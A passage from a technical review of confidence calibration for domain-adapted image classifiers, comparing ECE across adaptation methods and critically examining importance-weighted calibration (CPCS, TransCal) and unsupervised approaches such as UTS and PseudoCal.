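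| Method | Office-Home accuracy (%) | Office-Home ECE (%) | DomainNet accuracy (%) | DomainNet ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNM | 68.65 | 26.81 | 61.57 | 24.33 |
| ATDOC | 68.29 | 11.77 | 60.93 | 8.24 |
| SAFN | 66.66 | 17.39 | 55.42 | 15.95 |
| CDAN | 64.31 | 14.62 | 58.29 | 9.95 |
| MCC | 63.73 | 14.81 | 56.66 | 8.70 |
| MCD | 61.49 | 16.89 | 55.03 | 8.42 |

BNM and ATDOC differ by less than one point in accuracy on both datasets, but BNM's ECE is more than twice as high on Office-Home and nearly three times as high on DomainNet. BNM's ECE is also higher, by a smaller ratio, on Office-31 (14.27% against ATDOC's 7.81%) and VisDA (17.10% against 10.38%). ATDOC has the lowest ECE of the six methods on all four datasets and is also among the most accurate, so higher accuracy does not always bring worse calibration.

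On DomainNet, SAFN and MCD are also almost equally accurate, yet SAFN's ECE is nearly twice as high. SAFN trains the network to produce longer feature vectors. The last layer multiplies the features by its weights, so longer features tend to give larger logits, much as a lower temperature would. This plausibly explains the difference, but the two methods differ in other ways too.

A method's family doesn't predict its calibration well either. MCC and BNM are both related to entropy minimisation, but MCC's ECE is close to that of CDAN, an adversarial method. The setting also matters, since an objective that works well when the classes match can apparently do badly when they don't. In the partial-set version of Office-Home, ATDOC has the highest ECE of the three methods tested, at 19.35%, compared with 14.02% for MCC and 11.13% for PADA, an adversarial method designed for this setting.

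Details of training may matter as much as the choice of method. On the three Office-Home tasks with clip art as the target, Wang and colleagues report ECE values for CDAN that average 39.6%. Hu and colleagues report an average of 22.9% for the same method, tasks and architecture. Differences in training length or in the variant of CDAN might explain this gap. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the methods have the same name.

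### Changing only the objective

BNM and ATDOC differ in too many ways to show which part of the objective raises confidence. DANN and DANN+E are closer to a controlled comparison. The "+E" comes from *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), the paper that introduced CDAN, where it stands for a weight on each image in the discriminator's loss:

$$w=1+e^{-H(p)}.$$

An image whose prediction has zero entropy gets a weight of 2, while one whose predicted probability is spread evenly over 65 classes gets 1.015. The weighting is meant to concentrate the alignment on images that are easy to transfer, but the paper also states that it encourages confident predictions. DANN+E presumably applies the same weight to the basic DANN discriminator.

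Penso and Goldberger report these adaptive ECE values, in percent and without any correction. The last column shows the number of tasks on which DANN+E was worse.

| Dataset | DANN | DANN+E | Tasks on which DANN+E was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 24.01 | 29.97 | 9 of 9 |
| Office-31 | 12.57 | 14.10 | 4 of 6 |
| DomainNet | 13.59 | 18.77 | 6 of 6 |
| VisDA | 33.23 | 31.79 | 0 of 1 |

DANN+E has the higher error on 19 of the 22 tasks. Two of the exceptions are the easy Office-31 tasks between webcam and DSLR photos, where both methods have errors below 3%. The third is VisDA, where DANN+E's error is 1.4 points lower. One task is weak evidence against the general pattern, but it shows that the effect isn't universal.

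The entropy weight seems to make the predictions better as well as more confident. With the oracle temperature, DANN and DANN+E have almost the same ECE on Office-Home, about 2.7%, but DANN+E has a better Brier score (0.63 against 0.68) and NLL (1.96 against 2.14). So its probabilities contain more information about the labels once their scale is right. The uncorrected Brier scores don't show this advantage, at 0.76 for DANN+E and 0.75 for DANN.

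Test-time adaptation, in which a model updates on unlabelled images as they arrive, shows the effect of entropy minimisation more directly because there is no source loss. Tent, a standard method, changes only the parameters of the normalisation layers. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily and had tripled by the end of the run. Because the type of noise didn't change, a network with fixed weights should have had a roughly constant error, so the entropy updates probably caused the rise.

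Jiang and colleagues came closest to isolating the change in confidence. They studied CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class, and recorded its predictions before and after test-time adaptation. They then looked separately at the images whose predicted class had stayed the same. Accuracy on these images can't change, so any change in calibration must come from the probabilities. They call the effect prediction-preserving sharpening. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, they found:

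| Method | What it adapts | Images with the same prediction (%) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | Text prompt | 82.85 | +12.90 | +10.50 |
| TPS | Class prototypes | 65.89 | +29.74 | +20.34 |
| TDA | Cache of earlier images | 89.93 | +8.78 | +8.59 |
| DPE | Text and image prototypes | 61.21 | +29.48 | +19.18 |

ECE rose by less than confidence did with every method. This may be because CLIP was somewhat underconfident on some of these images, so the first part of the rise in confidence improved calibration.

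The comparison shows that adaptation itself worsened calibration on these images, but not that an entropy loss was responsible, since the four methods work in different ways. TDA, for example, refines its predictions using stored features and pseudo-labels from earlier images. Jiang and colleagues also found that methods and datasets with larger falls in entropy tended to have larger rises in ECE. This is only a correlation, because the methods and datasets also differ in other ways.

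In other experiments, changing the objective also changed calibration. TPT tunes the text prompt to make predictions less uncertain across altered copies of an image. In one comparison in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026), TPT had an ECE of 21.20%. O-TPT, which also pushes the text features of different classes apart, had 7.88%, and the paper's own objective had 5.68% while also improving accuracy. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* replaced entropy with energy, a score that a network can lower by raising all its logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Calibration error then fell as adaptation went on. Both results come from papers that propose the better-performing objective, so independent tests would be useful. Still, they suggest that improving accuracy on the target doesn't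 have to make calibration worse.

Entropy minimisation doesn't always lead to overconfidence. *MIRA* (2026) reports that under entropy-based test-time adaptation, a ResNet-34 was overconfident but an EfficientNet-B0 was underconfident, and neither network's calibration gap closed as more images arrived. Minimising entropy raises confidence, but the final level also depends on how confident the network was at the start and how far the updates move it. Some sharpening would improve the calibration of an underconfident network.

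### Do label smoothing and mixup prevent it?

Two common training techniques discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the labelled class, for example from 1 to 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion.

SHOT uses label smoothing and DINE uses mixup, but Hu and colleagues found that both still had large expected calibration errors (ECE). On DomainNet, the ECE was 17.88% for SHOT and 21.81% for DINE. On ImageNet-Sketch, SHOT had an accuracy of 34.29% and an ECE of 34.71%, while DINE's figures were 22.27% and 58.85%. If DINE was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 81%, or about 3.6 times its accuracy.

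These figures show that the techniques don't prevent miscalibration, though they may reduce it. Testing this would require training SHOT without label smoothing and DINE without mixup. Smoothing might not be enough in SHOT because it is applied while the source model learns from labelled photographs, and the later entropy minimisation on the target pushes confidence back up.

Smoothing the pseudo-labels themselves would at least act during adaptation. If each pseudo-label is given a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9. But that confidence is the same however accurate the pseudo-labels are. If 60% of them are correct, the model would still be 30 points overconfident, and if 95% are correct, it would be 5 points underconfident. A developer would need to know the accuracy on the target to choose the right amount of smoothing, just as they would to choose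 the right temperature.

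## Can reweighted source data calibrate the model for the target?

The source temperature is too low because the model makes fewer mistakes on source images than on target images. Importance weighting gives source images that look more like the target a greater influence on the fitted temperature. If the model also makes more mistakes on those images, the fitted temperature rises towards the oracle's.

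### Why weighting can work

Suppose every image in the source and target domains shows either a detailed scene or a single object on a plain background. Detailed scenes make up 80% of the source but 20% of the target. In both domains the model correctly classifies 95% of detailed images and 60% of plain images, so its accuracy is 88% on the source and 67% on the target.

An image's importance weight is its density in the target divided by its density in the source, $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. Detailed images get a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and plain ones get $0.8/0.2=4$. The weighted accuracy on the source is then

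$$0.8\times0.25\times0.95+0.2\times4\times0.60=0.67.$$

This equals the target accuracy, although the calculation uses only source labels. If the model gives every image a margin of 4, as in the earlier two-class example, weighting raises the fitted temperature from 2.01 to the oracle temperature of 5.65.

The same calculation works for any loss $\ell(x,y)$ that has a value for each labelled image, such as NLL or the Brier score. Multiplying and dividing by the source density gives

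$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell]=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx=\int\sum_y \ell(x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,w(x)\,p_s(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_s[w\,\ell].$$

Both integrals contain the same $P(y\mid x)$, so the identity holds only under covariate shift. If the model got only 40% of the plain target images right, its target accuracy would be 51%, but the weighted estimate would still be 67%. We can't detect this discrepancy from unlabelled target images.

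The source must also contain every kind of image that occurs in the target. If some of the clip art is black silhouettes and no photograph looks like one, reweighting the photographs cannot show how well the model recognises silhouettes. The weights have to be right too, which is difficult because nobody knows the two densities.

### Estimating the weights

A developer can estimate the ratio of the densities without estimating either of them. The usual way is to train a discriminator to tell source images from target images, generally using the network's features instead of the pixels. With equal numbers of images from each domain, Bayes' rule gives the ideal discriminator's probability that an image comes from the source as

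$$g(x)=\frac{p_s(x)}{p_s(x)+p_t(x)}=\frac{1}{1+w(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{g(x)}-1.$$

If the numbers differ, the developer multiplies this by the number of source images divided by the number of target images.

If the discriminator gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the source, the image gets a weight of 0.25. At 20%, the weight is 4. When the probability is low, small errors in it become large errors in the weight. A probability of 2% gives a weight of 49, while 1% gives 99. So the discriminator has to be well calibrated itself, and it can overfit in the same way as the classifier that the developer wants to correct.

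### How a few images can dominate

Even correct weights can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 validation images have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but those ten images carry just over half of the total. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{990\times0.5^2+10\times50.5^2}\approx39.$$

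The weighted estimate is about as noisy as an unweighted one from 39 images. If accuracy is 70%, weighting raises the standard error from 1.4 points to 7.4. If every image also has a margin of 4, the correct temperature is 4.7, but overestimating accuracy by 7.4 points would give a fitted temperature of 3.3, and underestimating it by the same amount would give 7.7.

This problem is worse on Office-Home because its domains are small. The art domain has 2,427 images, so a 20% validation split contains about 485. The same pattern of weights would leave an effective sample of 19 images for 65 classes.

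The noise depends on how different the domains are. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, bound the variance of the weighted loss using the Rényi divergence between target and source. In its simplest form, the bound depends on the average squared weight on the source, which is 25.75 in the example. Dividing 1,000 by this gives the same 39. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, also object that the performance of such methods depends heavily on how much the domains differ.

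### Weighted Platt and temperature scaling

Pampari and Ermon apply the identity directly. They train a discriminator on the adapted network's features, compute a weight for each source validation image and minimise the weighted NLL. They do this for both temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs and can change the predicted class.

Pampari and Ermon first tested the idea with correct weights. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and mixed them in different proportions for source and target, which makes the true weights easy to calculate. Changing the class frequencies is label shift, but it also counts as covariate shift if every image has only one possible class. When the ratio of the two classes changed from 1:4 to 4:1, the source temperature left an ECE of 12.4%. Weighting cut this to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% achieved with target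 labels. But adding enough noise to the true weights made calibration worse than with no correction. With very small validation sets, weighting could also do worse than ordinary source calibration.

On real shifts, they had to estimate the weights. The table shows their average ECE, in percent, for CDAN over the twelve Office-Home tasks. Without correction, it is 10.3%.

| Calibrator | Fitted on source | Fitted on weighted source | Fitted on target labels |
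|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.6 | 9.8 | 3.6 |

Weighting clearly helped Platt scaling, which had made calibration worse when fitted on unweighted source data. It did not improve temperature scaling on average: calibration error fell on six tasks and rose on the other six. On Office-31, where the networks had trained only on the source, weighting lowered the average ECE of temperature scaling from 7.0% to 5.9%. That gain came entirely from one task, webcam to Amazon, where ECE fell from 13.6% to 3.9%. The average over the other five tasks rose slightly.

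Pampari and Ermon suggest that the discriminator may have overfitted when one domain was much larger than the other, or that the validation sets were too small. They don't claim that estimated weights can match target labels. The experiments indicate that the identity works when the weights are known but is unreliable when a discriminator has to estimate them.

### CPCS

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) proposed CPCS in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It uses the Brier score instead of NLL, partly because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that can't be negative. A calibrator's calibration error on the target therefore can't exceed its Brier score there.

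The target Brier score is unknown, so they bound it using the source labels and the discriminator. Let $\hat f$ be the vector of calibrated probabilities, $c$ the true class frequencies among target images that get the same probabilities, and $\hat g$ the estimated discriminator. If no true weight exceeds $U$, the derivation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_t\|\hat f-c\|^2\le\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\|\hat f-y\|^2\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\hat g}-\tfrac12\Bigr)\right]+(1+U)^4\,\Delta.$$

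Here $\Delta$ is the discriminator's squared error minus that of the ideal discriminator. (The printed theorem takes the middle expectation over the target, but the derivation takes it over the source, where the labels are.) CPCS first trains the discriminator to reduce $\Delta$ and calibrates the discriminator with its own temperature. It then chooses the classifier's temperature by minimising the weighted Brier term.

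The factor $(1+U)^4$ comes from the formula for the weights. A small error in $g$ is multiplied by about $1/g^2=(1+w)^2$ in the weight $w=1/g-1$, and squaring the error produces the fourth power. With a largest weight of 4, the factor is 625, so the discriminator's probabilities must be within about 0.4 percentage points of the ideal ones to keep the last term below 0.01. With a largest weight of 50.5, the factor is about 7 million, and the bound guarantees almost nothing because a Brier score can't exceed 2.

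The bound also pulls the calibrator towards the source. Since $1/\hat g-\tfrac12$ equals the estimated weight plus one half, the two kinds of image in the first example would get weights of 0.75 and 4.5 instead of 0.25 and 4. After normalisation, the weighted accuracy would be 74% instead of 67%, even with a perfect discriminator. A margin of 4 would then give a temperature of 3.8 instead of 5.65. The extra half matters less when the important weights are large, but the noise is also worst in that case.

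Park and colleagues add feature alignment to keep the weights small. They train an extra layer on top of the classifier's features so that a discriminator can't distinguish the domains, then freeze that layer and train the discriminator again. The original classifier still chooses the class, but the full method trains a new network to produce the confidence for that class, rather than only fitting a temperature.

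They tested it on three digit datasets (MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers) and on Office-31. The classifiers were trained only on source data. The table gives some of their ECE values in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Shift | No correction | Source temperature | Weights only | Weights and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.43 | 36.89 | 7.68 | 10.58 |
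| MNIST to USPS | 21.26 | 12.16 | 15.92 | 10.85 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 33.94 | 28.63 | 26.08 | 21.59 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 59.96 | 10.28 | 25.47 | 8.57 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 35.09 | 66.21 | 65.89 | 21.25 |

The full method beat the source temperature on all of these shifts, but the improvement didn't come only from the weights. From DSLR to Amazon, weighting alone hardly changed the error, and alignment without weights already brought it down to 21.39%. On two of the digit shifts, weighting alone made calibration worse than the source temperature. From USPS to MNIST, weighting produced nearly all of the improvement, and adding alignment raised the error again.

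The results also varied a lot between runs. On the shift from MNIST to SVHN, the full method's ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and Park and colleagues found that the weights of individual images differed greatly between runs. Most MNIST digits had weights close to zero on that shift, so the effective sample size was small and very few images determined the calibration.

### TransCal

Wang and colleagues designed TransCal to reduce both the bias and the noise of weighted calibration. They replaced the Brier score with a weighted version of ECE, the measure they prefer. The method works as follows:

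1. Adapt the network with any method and fix its weights.
2. Compute features for the source training images, the source validation images and the target images, repeating images from the smaller domain until both have the same number.
3. Train a logistic regression to separate source training features from target features.
4. Use it to compute an estimated weight $\hat w$ for each source validation image.
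5. Find the temperature $T$ and the power $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that together minimise the ECE weighted by $\hat w^{\lambda}$, after two corrections for noise.
6. Divide the target logits by $T$.

The power $\lambda$ shrinks large weights much more than small ones. Take the 1,000 images from before and suppose the model gets 60% of the ten heavy images right and 95% of the others:

| $\lambda$ | Weight of each heavy image | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size | Weighted accuracy |
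|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5% | 39 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 9% | 595 | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 95% |

At $\lambda=0$ every image has the same weight, so the method ignores the target. Intermediate values greatly reduce noise, but they also make the estimated accuracy too high if the original weights were correct.

The two corrections in the fifth step are control variates, a standard way to reduce noise in an estimate. Suppose $u$ is the estimate of interest and $t$ is another quantity, measured on the same images, whose true average $\tau$ is known. If $t$ comes out too high in this sample and the two tend to rise together, then $u$ is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

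$$u^*=u-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,(t-\tau),$$

and its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of $u$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $t$. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues first correct the estimate using the average weight, because true importance weights average 1. If the validation set had contained 12 heavy images instead of 10, the average weight would have been 1.1, a sign that the sample overrepresents them. They then make a second correction based on whether each source prediction is correct. They use the model's average confidence as the expected accuracy, since the two are equal when a model is perfectly calibrated on the source.

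### TransCal's own results

In the main results table, CDAN's average ECE on Office-Home is 26.8% without correction, 16.8% with the source temperature, 19.8% with CPCS, 13.5% with TransCal and 6.2% with the oracle. These averages cover nine tasks, and a fuller table in the appendix shows that the main table has the last few entries for the calibrated models in the wrong columns. The averages below cover all twelve tasks and use the individual results from both tables. With these averages, TransCal's advantage for CDAN is somewhat smaller.

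| Adaptation method | No correction | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 27.9 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| MCD | 28.8 | 21.2 | 21.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| MDD | 23.0 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 13.7 | 6.0 |

TransCal has the lowest average error of the usable methods for all three models, but its error is still at least twice the oracle's. CPCS is worse on average than the source temperature for all three. With CDAN, TransCal beat the source temperature on eight of the twelve tasks. On one of the other four, from product pictures to clip art, its ECE was 40.4%, compared with 42.1% uncorrected and 32.9% with the source temperature.

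TransCal also lowered ECE outside Office-Home. For MCD on VisDA, ECE was 23.2% with the source temperature and 7.8% with TransCal. On twelve tasks that transfer a sentiment classifier between Amazon reviews of different product types, average ECE fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while the oracle reached 2.2%.

For CDAN, TransCal's average ECE over the twelve tasks rises from 15.6% to 16.9% without the learned power and to 20.0% without the control variates. The version without control variates does worse than the plain source temperature, even though it still shrinks the weights. For MDD on VisDA, the control variates also made the results more stable, reducing the spread from 5.74 points to 1.20, while the average ECE fell only from 17.2% to 16.1%.

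These first results are good, but other researchers have got much worse ones when rerunning the method. Its objective may therefore not estimate the calibration error on the target.

### Does the objective estimate target error?

The importance-weighting identity applies to averages of a loss that is computed separately for each image. ECE is computed for a group of images, as the absolute difference between the group's accuracy and its confidence, but Wang and colleagues write it as if it were a per-image loss.

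A developer could use weighted averages of accuracy and confidence within each bin, which would converge to the right values as the sample grew if the weights were correct. But in a small sample, taking the absolute value of the gap between accuracy and confidence turns noise into apparent error. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the target, with all its predictions in a single bin. If its weighted gap has a standard error of 7.4 points, as in the example with 39 effective images, the absolute value will still average about 6 points. Dividing the images among 15 bins can only increase this average.

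Taking the absolute gap between confidence and correctness for each image separately would satisfy the identity but would not measure calibration error. If the model has accuracy $a$ and gives every image the same confidence $p$, the average gap is $a(1-p)+(1-a)p$. If more than half of the predictions are correct, this is lowest at $p=1$, so minimising it would make the model as confident as possible.

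Minimising over $\lambda$ is a more serious problem. The calibration error under a particular weighting can be small because the temperature suits the target or because the weighting suits the temperature. In the example of the 1,000 images, where accuracy is 60% on the heavily weighted ones and 95% on the rest, the weighted accuracy can take any value from 77% to 95% depending on $\lambda$. If the model has the same confidence on every image and a temperature sets that confidence to 85%, then $\lambda=0.8$ gives a weighted accuracy of 85% and an apparent calibration error of zero. With a margin of 4, every temperature from 1.4 to 3.3 can reach zero error in this way before the control variates are applied, but if the original weights are correct, only 3.3 is right for the target.

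With several bins and real data, the objective will usually have a single best point, but there is no reason to expect that point to have the most accurate weights. Wang and colleagues show in their plots that the $\lambda$ that minimises the objective differs between tasks, and they conclude that it has to be learned for each one. They don't show that the learned value brings the estimate closer to the true target error. Noise probably also biases the choice, because smaller values of $\lambda$ increase the effective sample size and so reduce the spurious part of the ECE.

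Their theoretical argument for shrinking the weights is similar to the one behind CPCS. The bound on the error in the estimated weights grows with the fourth power of $M+1$, where $M$ is the largest weight, and they conclude that a smaller $M$ means less bias. But the true weights depend only on the two domains, so raising the estimates to a power doesn't shrink them. If the estimates were exact, it would introduce an error.

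One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues made much the same point, writing that controlling the largest weight might add bias even if it reduced the overall error. That reviewer was satisfied with the authors' reply and recommended acceptance. A second reviewer objected that part of the derivation treated the source and target densities as summing to one. The published version uses the discriminator's probabilities for the two domains, which do sum to one, so that objection no longer applies. The second reviewer also warned that importance weights are prone to poor point estimates and asked for tests on language data. The published paper includes the sentiment experiment.

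The control variates bias the estimate of the target's calibration error. True weights average 1, but shrinking them generally lowers the average, to 0.77 in the example at $\lambda=0.5$. The first correction still assumes an average of 1, so it shifts the estimate as well as making it less noisy. The second correction assumes that the model's source accuracy equals its confidence. This is roughly true at the source temperature, but the method is supposed to find the target temperature, at which the model is usually underconfident on the source. The ablations suggest that the reduction in noise was worth the bias in these experiments.

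### What alignment does to the weights

All three methods compute their weights on features and rely on alignment to keep the weights small. Pampari and Ermon argue that aligned source and target features overlap more than the original images do, which reduces the noise and makes it more likely that every target image has a source counterpart.

But the same alignment removes the information needed to estimate the weights. If it succeeds completely, the best discriminator gives every image a 50% chance of coming from the source, and every weight is 1. The effective sample size is then the full sample, but weighted temperature scaling becomes ordinary temperature scaling on the source data.

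Alignment can also break the covariate-shift assumption. Even if the probability of each label given the image is the same in both domains, the probability given the features may differ, because features discard part of the image. In the earlier one-dimensional problem, where alignment led the classifier to mislabel every target point, all the weights would equal 1 and the target accuracy estimated from the source labels would be 100%.

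Actual networks are far from perfectly aligned. In Wang and colleagues' plots of the estimated weights, the largest are around 40 from art to real-world photographs and around 300 from product pictures to art. A weight of 300 means the discriminator assigns only a 0.3% probability that the image comes from the source. Raising the weights to the learned powers of 0.67 and 0.53 reduces the largest to about 12 and 20, respectively. So TransCal does more than reproduce the source temperature on these tasks, but a few images have a great deal of influence on the result.

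### Are target-like source images harder to classify?

For weighting to correct the source accuracy, the model's accuracy has to differ between images with large and small weights. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Since the weights average 1 on the source,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[w\,r]=\mathbb{E}_s[r]+\mathrm{Cov}_s(w,r).$$

The weighted accuracy differs from the source accuracy by exactly the covariance. In the example with detailed and plain images, the covariance is −0.21, which lowers the accuracy from 88% to 67%. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of source image, the covariance would be zero and the weighted accuracy would equal the source accuracy, however much the proportions changed.

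Penso and Goldberger checked this on the Office-Home task from art to clip art. They sorted the art validation images by how strongly the discriminator classified them as clip art, divided them into five equal groups and measured the model's accuracy in each. Accuracy was about the same in all five, so giving more weight to the art images that most resembled clip art could not bring the accuracy estimate down to the model's accuracy on actual clip art.

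One explanation is that the discriminator learns the features that best separate the domains, which may not be the features that cause the model's mistakes. An art image might resemble clip art because it has a white background, while the model fails on real clip art because the shapes are simplified. If no art image had such shapes, the weights would provide little information about those errors, even if covariate shift held and the discriminator were quite accurate.

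Penso and Goldberger conclude that the assumption behind importance weighting is wrong, but this is a strong claim to base on one task with a large shift, and they also propose a competing method. Groups of equal size can also hide a difference in accuracy among the few images with the largest weights. In the example with ten heavy images out of 1,000, the top fifth would contain those ten and 190 ordinary ones, so its accuracy would be 93%, compared with 95% in the other groups. A plot of the five groups would look almost flat, even though correct weights would lower the estimated accuracy to 77%. Any such correction would be hard to trust, however, because it would depend on ten images.

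A fairer test would compare the weighted source accuracy with the true target accuracy on many tasks and report the effective sample size for each. This would show whether weighting fails because the weights are noisy or because the source images contain too little information about the target errors. Pampari and Ermon call better density-ratio estimation a crucial direction for future research, and it could help if noise is the main cause. But if source accuracy really doesn't vary with how closely the images resemble the target, as on the art-to-clip-art task, even exact weights would give an accuracy close to the unweighted source accuracy.

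## Can the model be calibrated from unlabelled target data alone?

If the labelled photographs contain too little information about the model's mistakes on clip art, a developer could fit the temperature on the clip art alone. Using the model's own predictions as labels is the simplest way to do this, but it makes calibration worse. As in self-training with hard pseudo-labels, every prediction counts as correct, so the best temperature approaches zero. The model becomes almost 100% confident on every image, and its ECE nearly equals its error rate.

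Hu and colleagues tried fitting the temperature on pseudo-labels for nine adapted models. One of them, adapted with CDAN from real images to clip art on DomainNet, had an accuracy of 52.98% and an uncorrected ECE of 9.83%. Fitting on all the pseudo-labels raised the ECE to 47.02%, which is exactly the model's error rate. Fitting on only the confident ones still raised it to 45.35%.

Soft pseudo-labels don't help either. They already match the model's output, so fitting a temperature to them gives 1. The developer needs another source of information about the model's mistakes.

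### Unsupervised Temperature Scaling

Mozafari and colleagues made an early attempt in 2019 with Unsupervised Temperature Scaling (UTS), which uses the class frequencies as that further source. Unlike ordinary NLL, its loss counts every class, with a weight $W_k(x_i)$ for class $k$ and image $x_i$:

$$T_{\text{UTS}}=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_i W_k(x_i)\,\ln\sigma(z_i/T)_k.$$

The weight is 1 for the predicted class. For every other class, it is the odds that the image belongs to that class, $P(k\mid x)/(1-P(k\mid x))$.

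Suppose a two-class model's predictions are right 60% of the time. The predicted class gets a weight of 1 and the other class gets $0.4/0.6=0.67$. The weighted loss is then lowest at a confidence of $1/(1+0.67)=0.6$, which matches the model's accuracy. But this only works if the odds used for the second weight are right. If the developer computed them from an uncorrected confidence of 0.98, the fitted confidence would also be 0.98.

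To correct the odds, Mozafari and colleagues assume that miscalibration multiplies all the logits by one unknown factor, and that each class is as common in the target as in the source. They then choose the factor that brings the total weight of each class closest to its known frequency.

However, class frequencies contain little information about accuracy. If half of the images show chairs and half show lamps, a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time can both predict "chair" for half of the images. Another problem is that, in the published formula, the weights of a single image add up to more than 1 unless the model is certain (1.67 in the example), while class frequencies add up to exactly 1. If the model already predicts each class with the right frequency, the match is therefore closest when the model is completely certain, as with plain pseudo-labels.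 The experiments don't show this behaviour, so the implementation may normalise the weights in a way that the formula omits.

Mozafari and colleagues first tested UTS without any shift, on twelve combinations of network and dataset. UTS lowered the NLL in all twelve, though by less than a temperature fitted on labels. It reduced ECE from 12.7% to 4.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, while the temperature fitted on labels reduced it to 1.0%. For a small network on MNIST, UTS raised ECE from only 0.7% to 2.0%.

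UTS had a better Brier score than the source temperature on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images that were rotated, shifted or made noisy, and it came close to a temperature fitted on labelled target images. These distortions leave the class frequencies unchanged, so they suit the method's assumptions. The tests did not include adapted models or changes as large as the one from photographs to clip art.

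### How PseudoCal works

Hu and colleagues use the model's behaviour on altered images as their source of information. Their method, PseudoCal, builds a new labelled set from the target images in such a way that the model gets some of it wrong. The starting point is the loss that defines the oracle temperature, split into the $N_c$ target images that the model classifies correctly and the $N_w$ that it misclassifies:

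$$T_o=\arg\min_{T>0}\;\frac{N_c}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\bigl[-\ln\sigma(z/T)_y\bigr]+\frac{N_w}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\bigl[-\ln\sigma(z/T)_y\bigr].$$

Plain pseudo-labels leave out the second term, which is the one that raises the temperature. PseudoCal restores it by blending pairs of images:

1. Fix the adapted model's weights and record its predicted class for each target image.
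2. Pair each image with a random partner and discard the pairs in which both images have the same predicted class.
3. Blend each remaining pair pixel by pixel, using 65% of the main image and 35% of its partner.
4. Label the blend with the predicted class of the main image.
5. Run the blends through the model and fit a temperature on the resulting logits and labels.
6. Divide the logits of the original target images by this temperature.

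The blend is $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$ with $\lambda=0.65$, and its label is $\hat y_i$, the model's prediction for the main image. If the model predicts "chair" for the main image and "lamp" for its partner, the label of the blend is "chair". The model's prediction for the blend counts as correct if it is also "chair" and as a mistake otherwise.

The procedure takes one pass through the target images and trains only the temperature. It needs no source data, so it also works after source-free adaptation. The blending works as in mixup, but it happens after training and with a fixed ratio.

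### The cluster assumption

These artificial mistakes are useful only if they are related to the real ones. Hu and colleagues base the connection on the cluster assumption, which is that the images of each class form a cluster and the decision boundary runs through the sparse region between clusters. The model is then more likely to label an image correctly if the image is far from the boundary than if it is close. Blending tests this distance, because adding 35% of an image from another class moves the main image towards the boundary. If the blend keeps the main image's label, the main image was probably far from the boundary, so that label is probably correct.

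For example, suppose a linear two-class model gives the main image a margin of $m_i$ in favour of "chair" and its partner a margin of $m_j$ in favour of "lamp". The blend then has a margin of $0.65m_i-0.35m_j$ in favour of "chair". If the partner's margin is 4, the blend is still classified as "chair" when the main image's margin is 4, because the blend's margin is 1.2, but it is classified as "lamp" when the main image's margin is 1, because the blend's margin is −0.75.

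Doubling all the logits wouldn't change which blends keep their labels, but it would double the fitted temperature, so the corrected probabilities would stay the same. This holds for any network, so PseudoCal fully corrects for a uniform scaling-up of the logits, which is one way entropy minimisation can make a model overconfident.

But an image can be far from the boundary and still have the wrong label. In the earlier one-dimensional problem, the classifier mislabels every target point after alignment. If those points are evenly spread, with the decision boundary in the middle, 73% of the blends keep their labels. A classifier that labelled every point correctly would get the same 73%, so PseudoCal would give the same temperature to models with 0% and 100% accuracy. A milder version could easily occur in clip art. If silhouettes of lamps form a tight cluster deep inside the chair region,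 their blends will often still be classified as "chair" and count as correct.

Hu and colleagues measured how well label changes correspond to real mistakes. For the CDAN model above, 52% of the correctly classified images kept their label after blending, compared with 28% of the misclassified ones. An image that keeps its label therefore has a 68% chance of being correctly classified, versus 53% for all images. So blending provides information about the mistakes, but not much about any single image.

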